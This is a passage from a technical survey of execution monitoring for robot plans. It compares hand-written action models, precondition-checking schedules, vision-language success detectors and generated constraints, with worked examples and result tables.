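With a detector this weak, the robot should still lean towards the kitchen after failing to find one object. If it also fails to find a sink, with the same error rates and independent errors, the probability that it is in the kitchen drops to about 0.29, and it should start to suspect the office.

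Bouguerra and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and on real robots. The approach saves work for whoever writes the models, because one statement about kitchens covers every action that ends in a kitchen. But someone still has to write that statement, and it has to be true of the particular house. A kitchen with only a microwave would trigger a false alarm every time the robot entered.

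Another option is to leave an action's outcome pending until there is more evidence. Micalizio and Torasso take this approach in *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan*, which deals with teams of agents whose observations may not be enough to infer the outcome of every action so far. Certain later actions in the plan, called target actions, provide sufficient conditions for inferring the pending outcomes within a limited time. In the kitchen plan, a dark cabinet might hide whether the robot has grasped the cup, but seeing the cup on the table after step 3 would confirm that it had. As with the rescue boat that counted its passengers only on arrival, the drawback is that failures are detected late.

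### When one failure proves nothing

The expectations described so far are either true or false. But many robot actions work only some of the time, even when the model is correct. If a robot soccer team expects opponents to intercept one pass in five, neither a single interception nor a single successful pass is a discrepancy.

Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes*, compare the results of many attempts with the model's predictions. Their monitor describes each attempt by a set of features and searches for regions of that feature space where outcomes differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain. It can then suggest corrections to the model that apply only in those regions.

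Suppose, as an illustration, that a team makes 100 passes with a predicted interception rate of 20%:

| Passes | Expected interceptions | Actual interceptions | Chance of at least this many if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 26 | about 9% |
| The 20 passes near one defender | 4 | 10 | about 0.3% |
| The other 80 | 16 | 16 | about 55% |

The total could easily be bad luck, but the results near the one defender almost certainly aren't, and the remaining passes match the model exactly. Changing the prediction for all passes would make it worse for 80 of them, so it is better to first find the region where the prediction is wrong. However, a monitor that examined 400 separate regions would find about one result this extreme by luck alone, so it needs stronger evidence as it searches more regions.

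Mendoza and colleagues demonstrated the method in robot soccer, where they monitored how well potentially unknown opponents intercepted passes. Soccer suits the method because a match provides many similar attempts. The method would be little help to a robot that fetches one cup, because the robot would have failed repeatedly before the evidence became significant. But it can detect a fault in the action model, which a monitor that checks each attempt separately would register only as a series of unrelated accidents. PLANEX1 had this limitation with its weak gripper, since it kept no record of its failed grasps.

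### Which checks are worth making

Sensing also takes resources. Wilkins did not have SIPE make further checks after a surprise because they could be very demanding for a mobile robot if it lacked good knowledge of what was worth checking.

Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, turned this into a calculation. Checking a precondition is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does. If the check is reliable, its expected value is

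P(precondition has failed) × (value of switching plans now − value of running into the failure and repairing the plan then)

and the robot should make the check if this exceeds its cost. Boutilier's example is a traffic jam. Learning of a jam on a road that the driver won't reach for hours may be of little use, since it may clear. Learning of it only when the car is standing in it is too late to choose a good detour.

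One of his test problems has three steps, and its values can be borrowed for the kitchen plan. The completed plan is worth 20. If the robot abandons it before step 1, 2 or 3, the best alternative is worth 12, 8 or 4. If it tries step 3 with the table occupied, it ends up with only 2. A check of the table costs 0.7. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a vase has been on the table from the start, and the robot will make at most one check:

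| Time of the check | Gain if there is a vase | Expected value | Worth 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Before step 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.6 | No |
| Before step 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.2 | No |

The robot should either look at the table before it starts or not look at all. The habit of checking each action's preconditions immediately before the action would make it look at the worst time here. If the chance of a vase were 1%, even the early check would be worth only 0.1, and the robot should go ahead without looking.

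Errors in the check can change the result again. Suppose the robot's vision system misses 30% of vases and reports a vase on 10% of clear tables. When it reports a vase before step 1, the chance that one is there is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%. If nothing on the table changes later, continuing is worth about 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 2 ≈ 12.1, slightly more than the 12 from switching. The robot should continue whatever the check reports, so the check has no value. On an equal mix of clear and occupied tables, this vision system would be right 80% of the time, which is between the averages of the two Rome monitors.

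Finding the best schedule of checks for a whole plan is much harder, because a check now is worth less if the robot will look again later. Boutilier treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of decisions when the true state is uncertain. A plan with n preconditions then has 2ⁿ possible states. The exact method took 2.7 hours on an easy three-step problem, and he stopped it after 21 hours on another. His shortcut treats each precondition as if it were the only thing that could fail, then combines the solutions while the robot acts. This took about six seconds on the easy problem and about four hours for a plan with 400 steps.

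On the one problem where the optimum was available for comparison, the shortcut's decisions were within 5% of the best possible value on average and about 17% below it in the worst case. All its decisions were optimal when every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold. The shortcut may miss cases where several small risks together justify abandoning a plan, even though none of them does alone. A refined version takes later risks into account, and on a five-step problem it improved the value by nearly 11% on average when preconditions were roughly 80% to 90% likely to hold.

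The larger obstacle is how much input Boutilier's method needs. It requires the probability that each precondition will fail, the cost of acting when it has failed, the value of the best alternative at every step and the error rates of every check. Boutilier assumes that people can obtain or estimate these numbers, and that preconditions fail independently of one another. A STRIPS or PDDL action description contains none of the numbers, so supplying them adds a lot of work for somebody who has already written all the preconditions by hand.

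### Effects that the robot records without checking

Even a complete set of probabilities wouldn't help if the action description were wrong. SIPE assumes that an action works whenever its preconditions and the other conditions it depends on are true, so its users have to write down every condition that matters. Konečný and colleagues observe that planners use very abstract models, although people often know more about how an action unfolds, such as its timing and its causes. They put this knowledge in a separate execution model. The planner's descriptions can then stay simple, but people have to write two models and keep them consistent.

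A cheaper course is to take the listed effects on trust, and this still happens in new systems. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose and repair plans, and a validation program to confirm that each plan is correct according to a fixed PDDL file. To execute an action, their published procedure goes through these steps:

1. Test the action's preconditions against the stored description of the world.
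2. Compute a route, and test it against a safety rule learned from recordings of earlier journeys. One version of the rule requires a clearance of about half a metre.
3. Drive the route.
4. Record the effects from the PDDL file as true.

No step checks whether the effects occurred, and Nukapotula and colleagues state in an appendix that they do not certify effects for individual skills. The system does monitor the robot's motion. If the navigation software finds no route or the robot comes too close to a person, the system can record a fact such as "route blocked" and plan again.

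This is defensible for driving, since the effect is mostly arrival and the navigation software can report that it has given up. The same procedure applied to a grasp would record "cup in hand" regardless of what the gripper had closed on. Even for driving, the record can be wrong. On the physical robot, the program used positions from one coordinate system and a map of regions from another, so the recorded region could drift from the real one. A robot that predicted what it should see on arrival, such as an oven, would have some chance of noticing the error.

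The validation program couldn't help with any of this, because it tests a plan only against the PDDL file, not the world. The robot completed four of five simulated search missions of one kind and three of five of another, although every plan the planner returned was valid. In the failed missions, the navigation software abandoned a goal between four and ten times. Nukapotula and colleagues attribute this to the robot being unable to carry out a correct plan from where it stood.

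Roboticists call a monitor model-based if it compares observations with the predictions of an explicit model, and model-free if it judges the sensor data without one. All the repairs described here are model-based. The Rome monitors learned to recognise objects, but their PDDL files still determined which relations to test, and Mendoza and colleagues kept their model and used experience to correct it. EvoPlan also has a model, and its effect lists would be enough to generate a question after every action, such as whether the robot is in region 4 or the cup is in the hand. But effect lists don't give the robot a reliable way to answer those questions from what it sees.

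## Asking a vision-language model whether the task succeeded

VLMs offered a way around this problem. A designer can give a VLM the robot's instruction and ask whether the robot carried it out, without having to list the action's effects.

The case for asking a vision-language model is strongest when an action's effects are hard to write down. In a simulated house used in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, one instruction was to "arrange 4 pointy objects in a square shape in the bed room". To monitor this with an action model, somebody would have to define "pointy" and "square shape", decide how crooked a square may be, and write a program to test both definitions on camera images. If the next user wanted a circle, somebody would have to define that too. Most people can tell by looking whether objects form a square, and a model trained on enough such judgements needs only the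 instruction and the images. The same model can then check every skill the robot has.

### Success feedback for a planner

Early systems still contained a lot of handwork. In *Inner Monologue*, the planner receives a success detector's report after each skill and can then repeat the skill or choose another. The team built three versions:

| Setting | Test for success after a skill |
|---|---|
| Simulated table | The object is within 4 cm of its target horizontally and higher than the target, according to the simulator's exact positions |
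| Real table | The object's detected centre is close to the intended spot, within 3 cm for stacking blocks and 10 cm for sorting fruit and bottles |
| Real kitchen | A trained classifier compares the first and last camera images with the name of the skill |

The first two tests are effectively explicit models of action effects, since an engineer specified where the object should end up. Only the kitchen version relied on a trained model to determine what counts as success. It used CLIP, which scores how well pictures and captions match but doesn't write answers. The classifier calculates the probability of success, and the planner receives a failure message if this is below a threshold. To reduce false reports of success, the team added a second model that uses the same two images to predict which of the robot's skills was most likely carried out. An attempt counts as a success only if the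 probability reaches the threshold and the second model predicts the skill that the robot was supposed to carry out.

In 120 kitchen runs, some of which people deliberately disturbed, the robot completed 31% of its instructions without feedback, 49% with success feedback, and 60% when a person also told the planner which objects were visible. In the real tabletop tasks, success feedback alone raised the rate from 20% to 40%, and adding an updated list of objects raised it to 90%, but each task had only ten runs.

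The single verdict did less well on the simulated table. One variant told the planner whether the last step had worked. Another had the language model first list the goals, such as "the cyan block is on the top left corner", and then reported after every step which of them were true. The variant with the list did better on all eight tasks, with success rates of 82% against 70% for putting blocks in matching bowls and 26% against 10% for stacking all the blocks. Both variants used the simulator's exact positions, so better perception can't explain the gap, but the planner with the list also wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped. A verdict on the last step misses a tower that falls over later, much as immediate expectations miss a beacon that somebody switches off after the robot has moved on.

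### One question for three very different settings

In 2023, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* replaced the separate tests with one question format called SuccessVQA (VQA for visual question answering). The team trained Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter VLM, separately for three settings: the simulated house, a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears, and head-camera videos of people doing everyday jobs.

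For the house and the gears, human raters watched each recording and marked when the task had succeeded, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A program then cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, reduced each clip to eight frames, and set the correct answer to "yes" if the task was done by the end of the clip. This method needed no action model, but people had to label about 547,000 recordings from the house and 102,000 of the gears.

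For comparison, the team used detectors that other engineers had built for one setting each: one for the house, and six for the gears, one per task. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the gear results averaged over the six tasks:

| Test | Specialised detectors | Trained Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| House, new recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| House, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| House, new agents and new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
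| Gears, familiar conditions | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Gears, different camera | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Gears, extra objects in view | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Flamingo did worse on familiar gear tasks, mostly on removing gears, for which it had only a fifth as much training data as for inserting them. (The familiar test set also included the training recordings, which inflates the scores in both columns.) But its scores fell much less when the camera moved, and this robustness is the main evidence for the approach from that time. The result for new tasks is much weaker. The model scored 59.3%, which is better than guessing but far below the roughly 88% that people reached, so in 2023 success detection for "any instruction" had not yet been shown. The everyday videos were about as hard, with the model scoring 62% on new videos after 99% on the training set.

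### From recording to verdict

Newer detectors follow the same basic procedure but differ in the images they receive. Guardian, by Pacaud and colleagues, uses the first and last images, which are enough for many tasks. *AHA*, by Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), combines all the images into one picture, with a row for each camera and a column for each moment. This simplifies the input but seems to reduce accuracy. When Pacaud and colleagues compared the two formats with several cameras, accuracy on execution failures was 83% with separate images and 74% with a combined picture.

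Some tasks can't be judged from the end state. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) uses ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other cameras. With final frames only, the chance that the detector scored a random success above a random failure fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on unfamiliar robots. Chen notes that even ten frames can miss a brief contact or a spill.

Most detectors are then asked about the whole action. For warehouse videos, the question in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is "Did the robot successfully transport the object?" Guardian also receives the overall task, so in the half-open cabinet example, it would have some indication that the robot is trying to get a cup. RoboJev's prompt adds rules for every task: the robot must have finished by the end of the recording, and dropping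 an object, putting it in the wrong place or doing the wrong task counts as a failure.

The simplest way to get the verdict is to search the model's written response for a "yes" or "no", but this is unreliable. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow the requested format, and one untrained model scored 1% on a test where guessing would have given 50%, probably because of its formatting. They also show a case in which a model's reasoning led to the conclusion that the robot had moved the object, but its final answer was "No".

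RoboJev skips the writing. Before a language model produces its next word, it calculates a score for every candidate, and RoboJev reads off the scores for "true" and "false". Leaving out two tiny corrections, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_true − s_false)/T))

where T is a constant that Chen fitted on separate recordings so that the probabilities would match the actual success rates. With T = 0.9, a lead of 2 points for "true" gives a probability of about 0.90. A designer can then choose the threshold to suit the job, and demand 0.95, for example, before the robot moves its arm past a cabinet door.

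Another option is to attach a small classifier to the model's internal signals. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) attaches three and combines their votes with the VLM's answer, which counts double. The classifiers can therefore change the result only if all three disagree with the VLM.

None of these readouts includes "impossible to tell", although that is sometimes the right answer. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public collections, who could not determine the outcome in 65 of them. Chen left those out of the accuracy figures.

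Speed depends mostly on how much text the model writes. RoboJev takes a median of 0.26 seconds per attempt on one high-end graphics processor. Guardian takes 0.68 seconds if it answers directly and 4.3 seconds if it reasons first. Reasoning first raises its accuracy on execution failures from 81% to 83% when both versions have trained on written reasoning. ARMOR, the warehouse detector by Qi and colleagues, takes 8 to 11 seconds on eight processors. These times are acceptable for a check between two steps, but all of these detectors normally judge an attempt after it has ended, which is too late to prevent a failure such as dropping a glass.

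### Retries, rewards, filters and evaluations

Navasardyan and colleagues list four uses for the verdict, and the consequences of an error differ between them.

The most direct use is to retry or replan. Pacaud and colleagues tested this on a real arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. The robot could retry up to three times after a reported failure:

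| Verifier | Successes in 60 undisturbed runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The VLM before failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained VLM helped the robot when many attempts were failing, but made it perform worse under normal conditions. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the VLM's poor ability to tell success from failure. When a robot usually succeeds, its monitor has more chances to raise false alarms, so a monitor that helps an unreliable robot may make a reliable one worse.

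The second use is as a reward for training a policy. Duan and colleagues used their detector, AHA, a little differently, in a system where a language model writes and revises the code that calculates the reward. Across five simulated tasks, AHA's explanations of failures led to a success rate 22 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's did. Chen has built RoboJev into a reward tool but hasn't measured its effect on learning, and warns that a controller can exploit the detector's errors.

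A detector can also filter training data. The Flamingo team trained a policy to imitate only the gear demonstrations that the detector had accepted. The policy then inserted the large gear in 30% of 100 attempts, compared with 33% when the more accurate specialised detector did the filtering. A few wrong labels apparently did little harm here, although the comparison doesn't show how much filtering helped.

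The last use is policy evaluation. Navasardyan and colleagues say that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real attempts, too few to tell with confidence which is better. Chen estimates the computing cost of 1,000 RoboJev verdicts at about $0.19, so a laboratory could afford to score thousands of attempts. But more attempts reduce only random error. If a detector tends to accept a mistake that one policy makes, it will overrate that policy however many recordings the laboratory scores.

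### How to manufacture a failure

Researchers need examples of failure to train a failure detector, but most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Making robots fail on purpose is slow and can be dangerous, so most teams create failures by altering successful demonstrations.

In a simulator, researchers can change the movement itself. Duan and colleagues wrote FailGen, a program that introduces one of seven faults into a successful demonstration: the gripper doesn't close, it loosens its grip on the way, it goes to the wrong position, it turns by the wrong angle, it doesn't turn at all, the robot does the steps in the wrong order, or it acts on the wrong object. The simulator's test for task success confirms that the altered attempt fails. Because FailGen introduced the fault, it can also fill in a sentence that gives the reason for the failure. Across 79 tasks, this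 produced 49,000 pairs of images and questions.

A recording of a real robot can't be rerun with a looser grip, so Pacaud and colleagues create failures by altering the instruction so that it no longer matches the images, or by replacing the final image with the first one, as if the robot had done nothing. To create planning failures, they use a language model to swap an object or a location in a correct plan, or a simple program to delete, reorder or insert steps. They also create extra successes by playing recordings backwards, so that "open drawer" becomes "close drawer". Grislain and colleagues use only mismatched instructions, but choose each wrong instruction from the same type of task. For example, they might pair a recording of a robot lifting a red block with the instruction to lift the blue one, so the detector has to distinguish details such as colour.

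| Detector | Where the failures come from | Training examples | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, Duan and colleagues | Altered movements in a simulator | 49,000 | "Yes" or "no" with a short reason |
| Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues | Altered simulated movements, real recordings with altered text or images, altered plans | 31,000, half of them successes | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| I-FailSense, Grislain and colleagues | Successful recordings with the wrong instruction | 6,000 for the real-robot version, half of them successes | Success or failure |
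| ARMOR, Qi and colleagues | Altered simulated movements, real warehouse failures | 9,000 simulated and 3,600 from its main warehouse dataset | A verdict and a written explanation |
| RoboJev, Chen | Real and simulated attempts from many collections, shortened successes, wrong instructions | 52,598 recordings | A probability |

With another 6,000 examples for validation and testing, Guardian's dataset comes to the roughly 36,000 in its name, GuardianFail-36k.

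Manufactured failures are easy to produce, but a detector may learn to recognise traces of the procedure that made them. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that such traces can be enough for a good score. Guardian's results fit this worry. It recognises 96% of the failures in which nothing has changed, and a detector could get many of those right by noticing that two pictures are identical. When the robot moved the right object to the wrong place, Guardian recognises only 61%. The gap may also exist simply because a robot that has done nothing is easier to spot than a pot on the wrong side of a burner.

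A different weakness of Chen's data is that other AI models labeled 10,216 of the recordings. Chen kept a recording only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it the same label with high confidence, and Claude Opus 5.5 could veto the label where its output was available. If all three models make the same mistake, RoboJev learns it.

### What the special training adds

The trained detectors usually beat the models they started from, but their lead over the best general models of the time was often small. On real robot failures from RoboFail, a test set made for the failure-explanation system REFLECT, AHA gave the right verdict in 64% of cases and GPT-4o with five worked examples in 57%. Guardian beat plain GPT-4o by three to six percentage points in four of five comparisons on real recordings and tied with it in the fifth.

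I-FailSense recognised 89% of 400 simulated failures of the kinds used to train AHA, although it had been trained only on mismatched instructions. Grislain and colleagues conclude that this ability carries over to failed movements. But the test included no successes, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Navasardyan and colleagues later measured a balanced accuracy of 0.50 for the released model across their own sources.

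ARMOR addresses a practical problem with labels. A warehouse's system logs record automatically whether a robot moved an item, but people have to write the explanations. Qi and colleagues therefore had many verdicts and few explanations, and trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learns to give a verdict and an explanation from the recording alone. If a recording has no written explanation, only the verdict counts.
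2. On fully labelled recordings, it receives either the correct verdict or the correct explanation and learns to produce the other.
3. It answers three times in a row, each time with its previous answers as extra input, and training corrects it against whatever labels exist.

In use, the model revises three versions of its answer in parallel for up to four rounds, stopping early if another round no longer reduces the uncertainty. It then returns the version with the lowest uncertainty, which can still be wrong.

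Most of ARMOR's gain in detection came simply from giving the verdict its own classifier, separate from the written text. On simulated tasks, this raised accuracy to 90%, from 73% with ordinary training on the same mix of labels. The further stages and revisions added only two points. They mainly improved the explanations, and the score for agreement with the human-written or generated reference rose from 0.46 to 0.72. On real warehouse videos, ARMOR's verdicts were right about 73% of the time, against 65% for Claude 3.7 with three examples.

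RoboJev allows the cleanest comparison, because Chen also ran the starting model, JEV-27B-VL, on exactly the same pictures. The figures are balanced accuracy:

| Test recordings | RoboJev | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra with four frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 attempts by a robot model included in training | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| The 80 of these on two tasks left out of training | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
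| 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories or robots | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

The special training raised the score on the familiar robot by about seven points and had no measurable effect elsewhere. The lead over GPT-6 Astra in the first row is small enough to be chance, even though Astra received fewer pictures. Chen had also looked at the test sets during development, so the 95.2% may be slightly too high. Still, the starting model reached 88% on the familiar robot without any robot-specific training, whereas Flamingo had been close to guessing without such training three years earlier. Using one model to judge many tasks is now much more realistic, mainly because general models have improved.

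### An expectation that nobody wrote down

To report a failure, a model still needs some idea of what success would have looked like. In these systems, part of that idea comes from the instruction, which names the goal, and from any general rules in the prompt. Another part comes from the labels. For the simulated house, the labels reflect what raters accepted as a square. For AHA, they reflect success tests that programmers wrote for each simulated task. These tests are explicit conditions, but they serve to produce training data, and the robot never uses them. The rest comes from the model's general knowledge of what open cabinets and tidy tables look like. RoboJev's results suggest that it relies mostly on this general knowledge when judging unfamiliar robots, since the starting model did just as well on them.

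An engineer can't read these criteria in advance the way they could read a kernel. To find the smallest angle at which RoboJev classifies a cabinet door as open, they would have to show it doors at many angles and note where its answer changes. The result may differ for another cabinet or in different light.

RoboJev outputs only a number, while Guardian writes out its reasoning, which helps somewhat in diagnosing a wrong verdict. Pacaud and colleagues had a person read 300 of Guardian's reasoning texts. The final answer always matched the text's conclusion, and 68% to 93% of the errors, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the images. An engineer who finds such a description can infer that the camera view probably needs more attention than the criterion. But a matching conclusion doesn't prove that the text includes everything that influenced the verdict, especially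 since Guardian learned to write these texts from examples that another VLM had generated after being given the correct answer.

Correcting the error is harder still. If the monitor keeps accepting the half-open door, somebody with an action model can replace "open" with "open at least 80 degrees", and every plan that depends on that condition will use the new version, provided the robot can measure the angle. With a success detector, the easiest fix is to ask whether the robot opened the cabinet *fully*. This may work, but Chen didn't test how RoboJev reacts to rewording and notes that similar models are known to be sensitive to it. Raising the threshold would reject more half-open doors, but also more successes at every other task that uses the same threshold.

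The remaining option is to label recordings of half-open doors and train again. One advantage is that a kitchen worker who has never seen a planning file can label a video, even for things that are hard to define, like a crooked square. But retraining may also change the detector's answers on tasks that don't involve cabinets. Chen added a penalty during training to keep RoboJev's answers on some of the data close to those of the starting model. On unfamiliar robots, a version trained without the penalty had a 0.85 chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, compared with 0.89 for the released version and 0.90 for the starting model. Chen trained each version only once, so part of the difference may be luck. Still, an engineer who retrains a detector to fix the cabinet should also retest it on cups, drawers and gears.

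## Expectations written by a language model or learned from data

A monitor can use specific expectations without a hand-written action model. A language model can write these expectations while the robot works, or a network can learn from labelled recordings what a scene should look like before and after an action. A program can also measure how successful runs usually unfold and raise an alarm when a new run differs too much. Most of these monitors check an attempt while it is under way, rather than after it ends as most success detectors do.

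### Constraints written during planning

A humanoid robot that carries a box across a room has the same problem as the delivery drone: it may drop the box long before the next check. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, have the language model that chooses the robot's skills also write down what must stay true during each one. They call these conditions constraints. For the box, the system goes through these steps:

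1. The language model chooses the next skill, "go to place B".
2. It continues writing after the word "Constraint:" and produces "robot holds box".
3. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM called BLIP-2 receives the current camera image and a question asking whether the constraint is satisfied. It can answer only "yes" or "no", which takes less than 0.1 seconds.
4. After a "no", the robot abandons the skill. The language model receives a note about the violation and chooses again, ideally "pick up box".

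The temporal-logic monitor for drones derived much the same condition by finding an effect that a later action needed. DoReMi has no effect lists to search, so its language model generates the condition from what it has learned about carrying things.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on a simulated humanoid and compared it with SayCan, a planner that assumes every skill works, and with two versions of Inner Monologue, which gets feedback only after each skill. One version got its feedback from the same VLM and the other got perfect information from the simulator. These are the success rates with the most severe disturbances:

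| Task | SayCan | VLM feedback after each skill | Perfect feedback after each skill | DoReMi | DoReMi with a fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past unexpected obstacles | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Carry a box, with a 4% chance per second of dropping it | 42% | 46% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food, with the same chance of drops and 10% failed grasps | 18% | 21% | 96% | 37% | 91% |

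The column for perfect feedback shows how much timing matters. Perfect feedback didn't help with the obstacle, because the robot learned about it only after walking into it. In the box task, the robot with perfect feedback succeeded as often as the fine-tuned DoReMi, but took 61 seconds on average instead of 37 because the feedback came late.

The food task went badly at first because BLIP-2 made many mistakes in cluttered scenes. If "positive" in the team's error counts means the constraint held, BLIP-2 rejected 27 of 105 satisfied constraints and accepted 8 of 33 violated ones. Fine-tuning it on only 128 image-text pairs reduced these errors to 6 and 1. On a real humanoid, fine-tuning raised success on a food task from 20% to 90%.

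Repeated checks make missed failures less serious and false alarms more serious. On the box task, the original BLIP-2 missed 6 of 28 violations in single images, yet the robot still completed 94% of its runs because the VLM checked again 0.2 seconds later. False alarms, however, accumulate over the 50 checks in a ten-second walk. At the fine-tuned VLM's false-alarm rate of about 6%, only 5% of walks would pass without an interruption if errors were independent. The actual results were much better, probably because neighbouring images produce similar answers and because the planner can choose the same skill again after a false alarm. Even so, a VLM that is accurate enough to check once at the end of a skill may raise too many false alarms if it checks 50 times during the skill.

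### Turning the constraint into a measurement

Some constraints are hard to judge from a single picture. For example, a teapot tilted slightly too far forward looks much like a level one. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a VLM, GPT-4o, to write a short program that measures the angle.

For each step, GPT-4o first lists the constraints that must hold during the step and, separately, those that must hold when it ends. DoReMi's published algorithm has only one list per skill and tests it throughout the skill, but some of its own example constraints can't hold for that long. For instance, "The robot is holding the red block" is listed as a constraint on picking up that block, but it can't be true while the robot is still reaching for it.

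A segmentation model called ConSeg then finds the relevant objects or parts in images from two cameras. With the help of depth measurements, the system reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces in three-dimensional space. GPT-4o receives the images with these shapes marked and numbered, and writes a program that takes their positions as input. For the box, the program could look like this (the names and the 3 cm tolerance are made up):

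```
def box_stays_in_gripper(gripper, box, gap_at_start):
    gap = distance(gripper, box)
    if abs(gap - gap_at_start) > 0.03:
        return False, "the box has moved relative to the gripper"
    return True, ""
```

The program compares the gap with its starting value because the centre of a large box is always some distance from the gripper. While the robot walks, tracking software follows the points and the program runs repeatedly without calling GPT-4o. If the program returns "False", the robot stops and the sentence goes back to GPT-4o for replanning.

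This also lets a monitor react before anything has gone wrong. When a robot carries food in a pan, a monitor that checks the distance between the food and the pan can detect that the food has fallen out, but one that checks whether the pan is within 15 degrees of horizontal can stop the robot while the food is still inside.

Zhou and colleagues compared their system with DoReMi, after replacing BLIP-2 with GPT-4o to make DoReMi stronger. All the tasks in this table took place in simulators. The first three rows are averages over 40 runs, three quarters of them with deliberate disturbances, and the last row covers 60 runs:

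| Task | Policy alone | With DoReMi | With Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a holder | 18% | 23% | 48% |
| Put a book on a shelf upright | 30% | 38% | 65% |
| Pour tea | 18% | 0% | 40% |
| Sweep half of 40 blocks into an area | 0% | 17% | 75% |

In the tea task, adding DoReMi's checks made the robot perform worse than it did with no monitor. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o misjudging the teapot's tilt from single images. For the blocks, the program counts points inside the target area, which was far more accurate than asking the VLM to count. On a real robot hand, the new system also beat DoReMi with every type of object tested. When a person removed transparent objects from the hand, the new system's success rate was 90%, compared with 60% for DoReMi.

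Task success depends heavily on the geometry. On the book task, using one camera instead of two reduced the success rate from 65% to 40%. In a real table-clearing task, it fell from 60% to 20% when the program used whole objects instead of simple shapes, although each version had only ten runs. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the monitor's alarms were correct, so it is unclear how much of the gain in task success came from fewer missed failures and how much from fewer false alarms. The method also covers only what shows up as movement or rotation. A gripper that pulls a drawer in the wrong direction may produce neither, and a half-closed tap can keep running without violating any geometric constraint.

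### When the generated constraint is wrong

A language model can invent a bad constraint or leave out an important one. The DoReMi paper's worked example seems to contain a bad one. The robot has to stack a red block on a brown one and a green block on top. After the detector reports that the red block is no longer on the brown one, the language model's next listed step is to pick up the green block, with the constraint that the red block is on the brown one. This may be a misprint for picking up the red block, but a real constraint of this kind would stop the robot immediately because it is already violated.

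A missing constraint is harder to notice than one that keeps stopping the robot, because it triggers no alarm. If the language model writes "robot holds box" but not "box stays upright", the robot can tip the box, break the eggs inside and still deliver it without the monitor reporting a problem.

In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how often such conditions are wrong. They had GPT-4 write preconditions and effects for cooking steps and asked five people to rate each of 30 steps. A majority of raters judged the conditions reasonable for 93% of the steps. For two much smaller models trained on GPT-4's output, raters accepted 77% of the preconditions and 70% of the effects. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better. But GPT-4's cooking plans averaged about 20 steps,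 and if errors were independent, a rate of 93% per step would mean that only about 23% of such plans had reasonable conditions at every step. The raters judged whether the listed conditions were reasonable, which does not directly test whether any important ones were missing.

As its one safeguard, Code-as-Monitor runs every branch of the new program on the current scene before each step starts, and GPT-4o rewrites the program if an error occurs. This can catch broken code but not a missing constraint. The tolerances, which people set in advance for common tasks and GPT-4o chooses for the rest, are another source of error. Zhou and colleagues have not yet studied how sensitive the system is to these choices under varied conditions.

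Unlike a kernel, a list of conditions generated by a language model comes with no proof that it is complete, but it may include conditions that an engineer forgot to put in the action model.

Generated constraints are also easy to read. Anyone who knows English can understand "robot holds box", and a programmer can change 3 cm to 5 cm in the code. But the system writes new constraints for each step while the robot is working. Unlike an edit to an action model, a correction to one list or program is therefore lost the next time unless somebody also adds it to the language model's instructions or to a stored table of tolerances.

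### Preconditions and effects learned from recordings

*ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) uses preconditions and effects without writing them down. Its network receives one camera image and a description of an action, such as "pour juice into cup", and classifies the image as showing the action's precondition, its effect, or neither.

To train the network, people label each recorded demonstration with the action's name, whether the action succeeded, and when the preparation, the core of the action and the period afterwards begin and end. A pretrained image model divides the picture into 256 patches, and one part of the network summarizes the general state of the scene. Another part combines this summary with the description of the action, so that the network can ignore irrelevant objects, such as broccoli on the table when the robot is moving a spatula.

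The training objective has two parts:

L = α L_condition + β L_consistency

The constants α and β balance the two parts. L_condition is the usual penalty for choosing the wrong one of the three classes. L_consistency uses the fact that an action should be recognizable from the change it makes. The program subtracts the summary of an image taken before the action from the summary of one taken afterwards, then compares the difference with the descriptions of all the actions in the current training batch. For demonstration i, the penalty is

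−log [ exp(S_ii / τ) / Σ_k exp(S_ik / τ) ]

where S_ik is the similarity between the change in demonstration i and description k, and τ is a learned constant. The penalty is small if the change is much more similar to its own description than to the others. A mirrored term compares each description with all the changes, and failed demonstrations don't count towards either term. This is a learned counterpart of the add and delete lists, which also define an action by the difference between two states. On a combined dataset, leaving out L_consistency lowered the accuracy of failure detection from 96% to 92%.

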